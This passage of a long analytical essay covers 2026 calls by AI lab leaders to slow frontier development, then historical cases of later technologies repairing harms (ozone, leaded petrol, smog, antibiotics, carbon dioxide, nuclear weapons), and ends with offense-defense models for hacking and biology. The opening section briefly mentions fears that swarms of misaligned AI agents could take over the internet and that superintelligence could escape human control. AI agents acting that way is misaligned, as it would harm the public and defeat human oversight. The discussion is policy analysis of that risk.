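The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive, and both companies endorsed the letter. By one count, about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's had signed, so the letter doesn't show what most staff think. Soares thought the letter was too mild. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2–20% or a 90% chance of disaster, the authorities would close it, and nobody would announce that it "could help create dramatically better commutes".

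The signatories wanted government help because each company is under pressure not to slow down alone. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma. Every company might prefer that all of them slow down, but each does worst if it slows while the others carry on. This is close to Bostrom's "safe first strike", and the danger comes from ordinary incentives. On 4 September, state lawmakers behind three AI safety laws wrote in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

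Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) came eight days later. He feared that a swarm of agents as misaligned as those in July, but more capable, could take over the entire internet within 6–12 months. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside each company, companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments to seek a global agreement. He said he hadn't supported a slowdown in 2023 because the models of that time were so simple that studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn much more from today's models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

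Yudkowsky and Soares would dispute that last step, because they doubt that lessons from weaker systems will hold on the critical try. Amodei does not share their pessimism. In January, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he had called the view that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". He argues for slowing down because he thinks a fix probably exists and developers need more time to find it. Altman gave a different reason, saying that society might need time to "harden" against new AI abilities, Axios reports. Narayanan and Kapoor could partly accept this argument from resilience.

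Not everyone in the industry agreed. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) reports that Huang's advice that September was to "run as fast as you can". By contrast, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports that Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team saying that AI companies were underinvesting in safety.

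On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. It also said that it would wait 14 days after training any frontier model before using it to improve later ones. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Six weeks is only about 6–12% of the extra year or two he had hoped for in September, but it was more than any competitor had forced Anthropic to do.

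The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who are trying to build superintelligence, proposed limits on how far such systems may exceed human abilities, with new safeguards before each threshold. As Business Standard summarises their reasoning, even an AI designed to follow instructions could become hard to control once people no longer understood its decisions. This is much of the case for treating superintelligence as an exception.

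Such a limit would require rivals to agree to it and a way to check that they comply. One expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks reaching such an agreement could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War nuclear arms treaties. Those treaties took decades, and thousands of warheads remain, even though both sides accepted from the start that the weapons could destroy them.

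## Have later technologies repaired the harm done by earlier ones?

Many people accept that later inventions have usually repaired the damage done by earlier ones, even though they treat superintelligence as an exception. Nobody can check every invention, but we can ask of several well-documented cases whether a fix existed, whether people found it in time, whether they used it, and whether it did less harm than it prevented.

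### Refrigerants and the ozone layer

Early electric refrigerators ran on ammonia, methyl chloride or sulphur dioxide. All three are poisonous, and leaks killed people in their homes. In 1928 Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, which then owned the refrigerator maker Frigidaire, looked for a gas that was neither toxic nor flammable. He and his colleagues chose a chlorofluorocarbon (CFC), a compound of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. In 1930 he demonstrated its safety by inhaling some and blowing out a candle with it. CFCs made refrigerators much safer, and manufacturers later used them in air conditioners, foams and aerosol cans.

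CFCs were safe to use in kitchens because they are so stable, but that stability also means they hardly break down in the lower atmosphere. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs drift some 20 kilometres up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and frees chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, loses it in a second reaction, and can then destroy another. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules this way. This is dangerous because ozone blocks the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts.

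The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, but other uses kept growing. In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over their Antarctic station was disappearing each spring, which no model had predicted. Two years later governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which at first required countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs. Governments then tightened it repeatedly. Rich countries stopped nearly all production by 1996, and developing countries did so by 2010 with help from a fund that covers their extra costs.

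This was in time to prevent most of the damage. In 2009 a NASA team simulated a world without the treaty and found that two thirds of the ozone layer would have been gone by 2065. But people were also lucky that industry had used chlorine rather than bromine, which destroys ozone far more efficiently. The chemist Paul Crutzen said in his 1995 Nobel lecture that if industry had built its products around bromine, there would have been a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere by the 1970s, before anyone understood the chemistry.

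Manufacturers first replaced CFCs with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage to ozone. The concentration of HCFCs in the air peaked in 2021, according to The Daily Climate's *Countries have successfully reduced harmful atmospheric gases*. Manufacturers then switched to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and do not deplete ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. Over a century, a tonne of the most common HFC warms the climate about 1,400 times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide, compared with more than 10,000 times for the CFC it replaced.

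In 2016 governments agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to cut HFCs as well, with a target of 80% by 2047. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that the cut will avoid 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026).

A shortage of money may slow the next stage. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, estimated that developing countries would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion from the treaty's fund for 2027–2029, as KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reports. In November 2026 governments agreed on $695 million, nearly half of it left over from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat. They had provided $965 million for the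 previous three years. Air measurements also show higher emissions of HFC-23, an especially potent greenhouse gas, than countries report, and nobody has fully explained the gap.

The newest substitutes, hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs), break down within days or weeks and hardly warm the climate, but some of them turn into trifluoroacetic acid, which builds up in water and is, by a broad definition, one of the PFAS, or "forever chemicals". KBC's *Civil society calls for increased funding to implement Kigali Amendment* reports that campaign groups at the November meeting warned of PFAS pollution linked to such refrigerants. They mentioned PFAS in the Nairobi River, but PFAS have so many uses that these may not have come from refrigerants. Scientists still disagree about how harmful trifluoroacetic acid is at expected levels. Many new household refrigerators instead use a few dozen grams of isobutane,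 which doesn't form the acid but is flammable, as some refrigerants were before CFCs.

The ozone layer is healing slowly. In 2022 a UN scientific panel expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The full text of the panel's next assessment was due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

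The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor guide to the trend. The 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the largest in a decade. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that traps cold air over the pole, and puts recovery in the 2070s. One NASA researcher calculated that the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-destroying chemicals were still at their peak level of around 2000. The hole was also shallower than some earlier large ones. Infobae's *La NASA monitoreó el agujero de la capa de ozono* (2026) reports that balloons over the South Pole measured a low of 105 Dobson units (the standard measure of ozone), compared with a record low of 92 in 2006. The best evidence of repair is that ozone-destroying chemicals in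 the Antarctic stratosphere have declined by about a third since their peak.

The recovery could be delayed by an old exemption in the treaty, which doesn't restrict ozone-destroying chemicals that factories use as feedstock (raw material for other chemicals). Negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would leak and that use would decline, but Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found that both assumptions were wrong. According to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6% now leaks. Emissions are therefore about 19 times what they would be if use had stayed at its 2000 level and only 0.5% leaked. At current rates, this could delay recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years.

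Some scientists have proposed cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. According to NOAA, the 2022 ozone assessment warned that this could deepen the Antarctic ozone hole and delay its recovery. A technical fix for climate change could therefore partly undo the repair of the ozone layer.

All four conditions largely held for ozone, and each substitute so far has probably done less harm than the one before, as optimists hope. But people took 44 years to learn what was wrong with CFCs, and the ozone hole will have lasted for most of a century by the time it is fully repaired.

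### Lead and smoke

Before he worked on refrigerators, Midgley discovered in 1921 that adding a lead compound to petrol stops engines from knocking. In 1922, before the fuel went on sale, scientists warned American health officials about lead in exhaust fumes. In 1924 five workers died of lead poisoning at one refinery in New Jersey. A government committee nevertheless found no good grounds for a ban. Engineers already knew that ethanol also prevents knocking, but nobody could patent it, and General Motors stood to earn far more from lead.

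The United States began to require unleaded petrol in new cars in 1975, partly because lead ruins catalytic converters, which clean other pollutants from exhaust. The average American's blood lead level fell by more than three quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021, 99 years after the first warnings. The UN estimates that ending the use of leaded petrol prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year. But the repair can't reverse the harm already done. McFarland and colleagues estimated in 2022 that lead had lowered the IQ of Americans then alive by an average of about 2.6 points. A fix existed from the start, and using it then would have prevented nearly all of this harm.

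Coal smoke took even longer to clean up. The diarist John Evelyn complained to King Charles II about London's smoke in 1661, and Buterin writes in *My techno-optimism* that the city's air was at its worst in the late nineteenth century. The Great Smog of December 1952 killed about 4,000 people by the first official estimate and perhaps 12,000 by later ones. In 1956 Parliament let local councils ban smoky fuels. Natural gas from the North Sea then gave households cleaner and often cheaper heating.

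Buterin's other example is China, where smog in 2014 was bad enough to shorten lives by an estimated five years or more. Fine-particle pollution there fell by about 40% between 2013 and 2020, after the government closed or cleaned up many of the worst sources. Buterin says the air often seemed as clean as in Western cities by then, but the national average was still more than five times the World Health Organization's 2021 guideline. Worldwide, outdoor air pollution still caused about 4.2 million deaths in 2019, many of which could have been prevented with methods that are decades old.

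### Crops and antibiotics

The Green Revolution dealt with a problem medicine had helped to create. After the Second World War, vaccines, antibiotics and insecticides cut death rates in poor countries much faster than birth rates fell, and many writers predicted famine, including Paul Ehrlich in *The Population Bomb* (1968). The plant breeder Norman Borlaug developed short, sturdy wheat that could carry heavy heads of grain without falling over, and other breeders did the same for rice. India's wheat harvest grew from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to a record crop in 1968 and 20 million tonnes in 1970.

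In a 2020 study, von der Goltz and colleagues compared 600,000 births across the developing world and found that infant mortality fell where the new crop varieties spread. They estimated that by 2000 the varieties were preventing several million infant deaths a year. This is better evidence than the common claim that Borlaug saved a billion lives, which has no careful calculation behind it.

The new crops needed a lot of water and fertiliser. Farmers in the Indian state of Punjab now pump out over one and a half times as much groundwater as nature replaces. Excess fertiliser drains into rivers and creates "dead zones" in the sea, and some of it turns into nitrous oxide, which warms the climate and destroys ozone. These harms are serious but much smaller than the famines people feared, and higher yields also spared forests farmers would otherwise have cleared. Borlaug himself said in 1970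 that he had won only "a breathing space", and in Punjab, at least, farmers have used much of that time to grow crops that need even more water.

Antibiotics have repeatedly needed replacing because bacteria evolve resistance to them. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned about resistance in 1945, and within three years more than half of the staphylococcus infections at one London hospital were resistant. Chemists developed methicillin in 1959 to treat such infections, and doctors found bacteria that resisted it about two years later. For a few decades, companies found new drugs quickly enough to stay ahead of resistance, but they have brought very few new classes to market since the 1980s.

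Antibiotics still save far more people than resistance to them kills, but a 2024 study in *The Lancet* estimated that resistance directly caused 1.14 million deaths in 2021 and forecast 39 million between 2025 and 2050. Deaths from resistance had halved among young children since 1990, largely because vaccines and clean water prevented infections, but had risen by more than 80% among people over 70.

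New antibiotics are scarce partly because they are hard to find and partly because they are hard to sell. Doctors rightly keep a new antibiotic in reserve so that bacteria don't adapt to it, which leaves its maker with few sales. The American company Achaogen won approval for one in 2018 and went bankrupt within a year. Better methods of discovery, including AI, would not have saved the company, because it had already discovered its drug. England has since begun to pay makers a fixed annual fee, regardless of how many doses its doctors use.

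### Carbon dioxide

President Lyndon Johnson's science advisers warned him about carbon dioxide in 1965. Bell Labs had already built a practical solar cell in 1954, but it was far too expensive to replace coal. Adjusted for inflation, the price of solar panels fell from over $100 per watt in 1976 to less than 40 cents by 2019, and it has fallen further since. Battery prices have fallen by more than 90% since 2010. Few people in 1990 would have predicted such declines, and they are one of the best recent reasons to be optimistic that fixes exist.

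But total emissions have not clearly begun to fall. They were about 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2025, according to a UN report summarised in Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). That was 0.1 billion tonnes less than in 2024, a difference well within the margin of error. Emissions from fossil fuels were still rising, and the total didn't rise with them partly because wildfires had been less severe. Much of the new solar power has met growing demand for electricity rather than replacing coal and gas. Cheap solar panels also do little to reduce emissions from cattle and cement.

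When governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, the UN expected 3–3.5°C of warming by 2100. It now expects about 2.8°C under current policies, so cheaper clean energy and new policies have already helped. If countries kept their current pledges and made similar efforts afterwards, warming would be 2.6°C.

Smog clears within days when people stop burning coal, but much of the carbon dioxide in the air will stay there for centuries, so the later a fix arrives, the more there is to remove. The UN report estimates that bringing warming back to 1.5°C would mean removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide this century, or eight years' worth of current emissions, and it isn't certain that anyone can remove that much.

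Politics has also become less helpful. The United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026, and that year's UN climate summit ended without its usual political decision, the first failure of that kind since 2009, according to Hindustan Times' *COP31 failure represents a serious setback for global climate action*. If solar power and batteries keep getting cheaper, more countries may cut emissions out of self-interest, which would matter more than another declaration. But the world will have warmed a good deal before that happens.

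### Nuclear weapons

No technology has removed the danger of nuclear war since 1945. A defence against a large attack would have to be almost perfect. To have even a 50% chance of stopping all of 1,000 warheads, it would need about a 99.93% chance of stopping each one. America's main system against long-range missiles has 44 interceptors and has hit its target in only a little over half of its tests.

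Some devices have reduced the danger from nuclear weapons. Since the 1960s American engineers have fitted the weapons with coded locks to prevent unauthorised use, and in 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line so that their leaders could talk in a crisis. Political changes have reduced the danger most. The world's stockpile fell from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000 today because the Cold War ended and governments signed treaties. South Africa dismantled its bombs, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the ones they had inherited from the Soviet Union. This progress can be reversed, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026.

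Weinberg would reply that the bomb was itself a fix, because it has deterred another world war. He may be right, but the danger remains, because a single failure of deterrence could kill hundreds of millions of people.

### The cases compared

The table shows years since the first serious warning. A "large remedy" is the first remedy that changed what many people did, and "nearly complete" means almost everyone concerned had adopted it.

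| Danger | Warning | First large remedy | Nearly complete | What did the work | Harm left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | 1974 | 1987 (13 years) | 2010 (36 years) | Treaty, substitute chemicals | Ozone hole for decades; warming from HFCs |
| Leaded petrol | 1922 | 1975 (53 years) | 2021 (99 years) | Bans, other fuels | Lasting injury; lead in soil |
| London coal smoke | 1661 | 1956 (295 years) | 1970s (over 300 years) | Law, cleaner fuels | Fine particles, mostly from other sources |
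| Food shortage | 1948 | About 1966 (18 years) | No | New seeds, fertiliser, state support | Some hunger; depleted groundwater; pollution |
| Antibiotic resistance | 1945 | 1959 (14 years) | No | New drugs, careful use, vaccines | Over a million deaths a year |
| Carbon dioxide | 1965 | 2010s (about 50 years) | No | Cheap solar power, subsidies, law | Continued warming |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | 1970 (25 years) | No | Treaties, abstention | About 12,000 warheads |

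Many of these dates are debatable. London's first remedy for its smoke took 295 years counting from Evelyn's complaint, but four counting from the Great Smog. The 1970 remedy, the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, left existing arsenals in place.

In the three cases that are nearly complete, laws made people give up the harmful substance, and a replacement made this much easier. In his reply to Buterin, Nielsen lists asbestos, lead, CFCs and DDT as examples of progress through giving up or restricting a technology, and thinks people are quite good at this even when the industry is very profitable. Leaded petrol suggests that people can also be very slow to give up a harmful technology.

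### Did people repair the damage deliberately?

Buterin says that repair "does not happen automatically", while Andreessen expects markets to supply it. Buterin's claim is only interesting if it means that profit isn't a sufficient motive, and that people also have to campaign, pass laws or pay for things that won't earn their money back. It must be true in the weaker sense that somebody has to design every device on purpose.

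Research into CFC substitutes at DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, comes close to a natural experiment. The company began looking for substitutes in the 1970s, when regulation seemed likely. It largely stopped around 1980, when regulation seemed unlikely, and started again in 1986 as governments negotiated a treaty. The chemistry was the same throughout, but the prospect of a law changed whether the research was worth paying for. Once the treaty was in force and governments had made substitutes profitable, DuPont and its competitors replaced CFCs faster than most people had expected.

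Companies developed CFCs without government pressure because the people buying refrigerators were the ones whom the older, toxic refrigerants might kill. Lead from fuel harmed everyone who breathed near a road, so a driver who paid extra for cleaner fuel would have received almost none of the benefit. The new crops and solar panels drew on both outside support and markets. Foundations and governments paid for most of the early work on the crops, and then farmers bought the seeds because they made money. Solar panels first sold for satellites and remote sites. From 2000, Germany guaranteed high prices for solar electricity, which created a mass market, and Chinese manufacturers competed to supply it.

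Instead of crediting the market alone, optimists can argue more convincingly that technology also indirectly produces the political effort to clean up, because growth makes people richer and richer people insist on clean air. In 1995 the economists Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger found that many kinds of air and water pollution rose with income in poor countries but began to fall before income reached $8,000 per person, in 1985 dollars. London and China fit this pattern.

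But it works best for harm that voters can see and that their own government can stop. Americans were the richest large population in the world for most of the time they burned leaded petrol. Carbon dioxide is invisible, and most of the damage from each country's emissions falls on people elsewhere or not yet born. Buterin therefore has the stronger argument on these cases, although he gives markets too little credit for making the remedies cheap.

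### How the choice of cases affects the answer

The table can support either optimism or pessimism, depending on which cases one selects. Repairs are nearly complete for CFCs, lead and smoke, and food is a large partial success. But the work on food is also unfinished, as it is on resistance, carbon dioxide and nuclear weapons.

Some of the distortion favours pessimists. When an industry fixes a fault within a year or two, hardly anyone writes a history of it, so quick repairs are missing from most lists. Exploding steam boilers killed thousands of people in the nineteenth century, but few debates about technology mention them. Recent dangers may also look worse than they turn out to be, because people have had less time to deal with them. Leaded petrol, for example, would have counted as a failure in 1980, when most countries had not yet phased it out.

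Other distortions favour optimists. A list of harms omits those nobody has noticed, so CFCs would have looked like an unqualified success in 1970. It also can't include a disaster that left no one alive to record it.

Existing collections of cases don't show how often people repaired the harm done by earlier technologies. The European Environment Agency's two volumes of *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2001 and 2013) give detailed histories of asbestos, lead, CFCs and other hazards. The editors chose cases where people had ignored warnings, so the volumes show how delay happens but not how often. The second volume also checked 88 alleged false alarms and found that only four were clearly false. That is a good reason to take warnings seriously, but it doesn't show how many of the real dangers people later repaired.

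A fair sample would start with technologies, not with famous problems. Researchers could list the technologies that came into wide use between, say, 1900 and 1950, pick some at random, and look for any harms each one caused, including harms that people fixed quickly. They would have to define "repaired" before looking at the results. They would also have to record any harm that is still unrepaired as "not repaired after so many years", as medical researchers do with patients who are still alive when a study ends. Counting these harms as failures would exaggerate how often repair fails.

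The sample would also have to be large. Even if the seven cases in the table were a random draw, three repairs out of seven would be consistent with a true success rate from about 10% to 82%, at 95% confidence. Estimating the rate to within ten percentage points either way would take about a hundred cases. A simple count would give a faulty boiler the same weight as a nuclear arsenal, so researchers would need to measure how much harm each danger did before the remedy arrived, and how much it could still do.

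## Does defence keep pace with attack as both improve?

Most of the harms in the historical cases were side effects, so nobody was trying to defeat the remedy. When the danger is a deliberate attack, such as hacking or a biological weapon, better technology helps the attacker as well as the defender. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue that these two effects often don't cancel out, even when both sides improve equally. In their main models, equal growth on both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later.

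Earlier scholars also treated the balance as a ratio of costs, such as Glaser and Kaufmann in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (1998). Sean Lynn-Jones gave the example of a state that must spend $3 million to defeat a state that spends $1 million. His example assumes that $6 million would be just enough to defeat a state that spends $2 million, but the ratio may change as both sides spend more. For example, a wall along a whole border is much more than twice as useful as a wall along half of it, because invaders can walk around the half wall.

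### Invasions and software flaws

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's first model, an army tries to break through a defended front. The attacker chooses where to strike, and the defender, who can't predict where, spreads troops evenly. The attacker needs a larger force than the defender at the point of attack because advancing soldiers are easier to hit than soldiers behind cover. Only a limited number of troops can usefully crowd into one place.

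Suppose a front has ten points, and an attacker needs twice the defender's numbers to break through at a point. Let one unit be the largest force that can usefully fight at one point. If each side has n units, the attacker can send a full unit to n points, while the defender, spread evenly, has n/10 of a unit at each. Overcoming the defender takes n/5 of each attacking unit and the rest breaks through, for a total of n(1 − n/5) units. That total is 0.8 when each side has one unit, 1.2 when each has two or three, 0.8 again at four, and zero at five. As both armies grow, more attackers break through at first, but eventually the defender has enough troops to hold every point.

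Garfinkel and Dafoe apply this to the Second World War. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of cost, and Germany went around it. They think doubling both sides' resources might have helped France. That is plausible, although the French also misjudged how quickly German tanks could get through the Ardennes forest. In 1944 the Allies tricked Germany into spreading its troops over many possible landing sites. With much larger armies on both sides, Germany could have defended all those sites well, while the Allies would have had trouble landing their extra troops because they were already running out of room on Sword Beach.

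The model leaves out reinforcements and treats every point on the front as equally easy to defend. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that the pattern held under reasonable changes to such assumptions. An earlier and far more detailed model by Stephen Biddle and colleagues, with several dozen parameters, produced the same pattern.

Their second model concerns "zero days", which are software flaws that an attacker has found and the defender has not. As an illustration, suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each independently find a share s of them. The attacker finds 100 × s, and the defender misses a share 1 − s of those, so the number that only the attacker knows is

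100 × s × (1 − s)

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attacker and defender each find 10% of them independently. The attacker then has about nine zero days, meaning flaws the defender hasn't found. If better tools raise both shares to 50%, the attacker has about 25. At 90% the number falls back to nine, and at 99% it is about one. So a tool that helps both sides equally can make a program less safe for years before it makes it safer.

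The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that nobody adds new flaws, and that twice the effort finds twice as many flaws until there are none left. The first assumption may be too pessimistic. If both sides run the same automated tool and find the same 50 flaws, the attacker has no zero days. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore think automation could help defenders by making discoveries overlap more, even while more searching helps attackers.

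Attackers also respond to how vulnerable a target is. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) presents a model in which rational attackers invest most in moderately vulnerable systems, because very weak systems take little effort to breach and attacks on very strong ones rarely justify the extra investment. A defender who makes a very weak system only slightly more secure may therefore attract more investment from attackers.

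### When defenders never catch up

According to Garfinkel and Dafoe, four conditions together are enough to produce this pattern. First, a defender who fully covers a route of attack can stop an attack there. Second, with enough investment, the defender can cover every route. Third, with less investment, there are gaps the attacker can exploit. Fourth, the attack fails if it is stopped on every route, but does real damage if it succeeds on even one.

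Missile defence probably fails the second condition. Suppose a ship's interceptors each have a 90% chance of destroying their target, and every missile they miss hits the ship. If ten missiles face ten interceptors, one gets through on average, and if 100 face 100, ten do. The defender can't keep adding interceptors because they would get in each other's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defensive drones might do better, since they can hover, coordinate and fight several opponents in turn, but they are far from certain.

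Software can also fail to reach the second half of the curve, because after a defender finds a flaw, it still has to be fixed on everyone's computer. Let c be the share of the defender's discoveries that a typical user has patched. The attacker can then use 100 × s × (1 − cs) flaws against that user. The table compares a user who installs every patch with one who installs half of them.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if the user installs every patch | Usable flaws if the user installs half |
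|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 |

The number of usable flaws peaks when s = 1/(2c). If c is one half or less, that number keeps growing until s = 1. Better flaw-finding tools for both sides never help a user with c that low, because they don't shorten the user's deployment lag.

Many organisations patch slowly. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes critical infrastructure, such as water and power systems, that goes unpatched for years or even decades because the operators can't switch it off or the software's developer has gone out of business.

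A defender's delay that used to be harmless can become dangerous if attacks speed up. Suppose attackers need 30 days to work out how to exploit a newly announced flaw. A company that installs the patch in 14 days is safe. If better tools cut the attackers' time to one day, the company is exposed for 13 days, even though it patches as quickly as before. Murphy and Stone expect AI to speed up attacks in this way, so they think slow companies will need to do more than catch up with today's best defenders.

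New code also makes defence harder because it brings new flaws. Suppose that each month programmers add ten flaws and defenders then fix a share d of all the flaws present. The number left over settles at 10(1 − d)/d, which is 90 if d is 10%, ten if it is 50%, and still about one if it is 90%. If AI also lets programmers write five times as much code, with flaws at the same rate, the number left over is five times larger in each case. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Andrew Lohn expects defenders to have more products to protect, and more complex ones. Murphy and Stone add that even security fixes can introduce flaws.

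The human body is even harder to defend, because it can't be updated like software. A vaccine is the nearest equivalent to an update, but it usually protects against only one disease or a few related ones. Chris Said, replying to an essay by the writer Maxwell Tabarrok, worries that if bad actors could easily make new viruses, people might need hundreds of vaccines. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that even a very capable AI model for predicting proteins may not easily find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker model.

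But if defenders can keep pathogens out of the body, they don't have to fix every weakness in it. The viruses most likely to cause a pandemic spread through the air, so air filters in buildings could provide the full coverage that vaccines can't. Filters protect people less when they talk face to face, so masks would still matter.

### The advantages of each side

People often say that a defender has to succeed every time because an attacker has to succeed only once. If a single flaw is enough for an attack, the risk can be serious even when the average number of zero days is low. In the 100-flaw illustration, when both sides find 99% of the flaws, the attacker has one zero day on average and about a 63% chance of having at least one. Both sides would have to find 99.9% before that chance fell below 10%.

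One flaw is often not enough for an attacker, because defenders can put several barriers in the way. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on Iran's Natanz nuclear facility, used four zero days. If an attacker needs a flaw in each of four layers, and has a 63% chance of having each one, the chance of getting through all four is only about 16%. That figure holds only if the layers fail independently, and an administrator's stolen password might open all of them at once.

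Attackers can also choose the time and place, as the Allies did in Normandy, and they don't have to follow the same rules as defenders. Criminals can attack a hospital without caring what they damage, but the hospital has to test a security update in case it breaks the equipment that keeps patients alive.

But the law hinders attackers too. Murphy and Stone argue that there are far more vulnerable companies than attackers with the skills to exploit them, partly because people with those skills can earn a good living legally. Investigators have also caught hackers through habits such as reusing malicious code. If AI does more of the work, attackers will need fewer skilled people and may leave fewer such clues. Many companies now survive with poor security because nobody has bothered to attack them, and they would lose that protection.

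Defenders know their own systems, and a software company can search its code for flaws before anyone outside has seen it. Defenders also usually have more money than attackers. Murphy and Stone cite a forecast that organisations would spend $213 billion on cybersecurity in 2025. But that money is very unevenly spread, and a large bank's security budget doesn't protect a small water company.

*A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance* argues that defenders' wealth limits how far the balance can shift. If $10,000 worth of drones could destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier, its owner would pay anything up to $10 billion for a defence that worked. This is a good reason not to assume that every new weapon will do all the damage it could. But the argument holds only if such a defence exists and the owner buys it before the attack. Even then, an attacker who makes a navy spend $5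 billion to counter $10,000 worth of drones has done a lot of harm. The argument is also weaker when the losses fall on someone other than the defender. A company that leaks its customers' credit card numbers rarely pays the full cost, so it has less reason to prevent the leak.

### Has the balance changed in the past?

Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, doubts that AI will upset the balance between attack and defence, because earlier technologies seem not to have done so. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet hackers have neither disappeared nor taken over the internet. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a millionfold without a noticeable rise in biological attacks. Deaths in war per head of population varied greatly between 1400 and 2013 but had almost no long-run trend, even though soldiers went from swords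 and horses to tanks and aircraft.

Tabarrok suggests this is because most attackers are also defenders. An invading army has to hold the land it takes, and hackers have to protect their own computers. A technology that makes attack easier therefore also makes attackers more vulnerable.

Replying to Tabarrok, Ben Stewart objected that war deaths are a poor measure of the balance between attack and defence. Castles favoured defenders until cannon could destroy them, and machine guns and barbed wire favoured defenders again in the First World War. NDU Press (2021), the US National Defense University's publisher, likewise describes a "constantly shifting balance" over history. Deaths also depend on medicine, politics and how often leaders choose to fight. A shift towards attack might even make war rarer. The political scientist James Fearon suggested in a 1997 draft of *The Offense-Defense Balance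 and War Since 1648* that cautious leaders may avoid war when attack is easy, because the outcome is harder to predict.

So the balance has changed, but new tactics and weapons have often changed it back. How long that takes matters a great deal. Another reply to Tabarrok credits the Mongols with an advantage that lasted sixty years, during which they destroyed cities. People have also been bad at foreseeing the changes. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that the European powers failed to predict the trench warfare of 1914, a failure that many scholars blame on not recognising how much new weapons favoured defence.

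Tabarrok's explanation also leaves out people who have nothing to defend. The computer scientist Wei Dai pointed out that someone who wants to destroy the world with a virus isn't trying to hold territory afterwards. David Manheim concluded that if the explanation is right about the past, it should make us *more* worried about biological weapons. The writer Gwern added that the record of past deaths can't include deaths from weapons nobody has built, such as bombs designed to spread long-lasting radiation over a continent. Normal governments have little use for such bombs. Few countries have had nuclear weapons, and only for a short time, so their restraint is weak evidence about what others would do.

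Tabarrok's evidence is still a useful starting point. Many people have expected a new technology to give attackers a decisive advantage, and it has rarely done so for long. Anyone who makes the same prediction about AI should explain why the usual adjustments won't happen. This is harder to do for hacking, where fifty years of experience count against the prediction, than for engineered viruses, where there is much less experience and a plausible explanation already exists.

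### Can strong defence in one field make up for weak defence in another?

Wei Dai also criticised Buterin's programme of defensive technology. He expected AI to speed up research in many fields at once, and argued that one field where attack is much easier than defence could be enough to cause human extinction. When 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, put this to Buterin in 2024, he replied that fields where defence is strong can compensate for fields where it is weak. Cannon defeated castles, he said, but it isn't clear that physical warfare as a whole favours attackers more than it did a thousand years ago.

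Nuclear weapons cast doubt on the claim that defence keeps pace with attack. Deterrence has so far restrained the governments that own them, but it may not restrain someone who is willing to die. Secure computers also seem unlikely to protect anyone from a biological virus that is already spreading.

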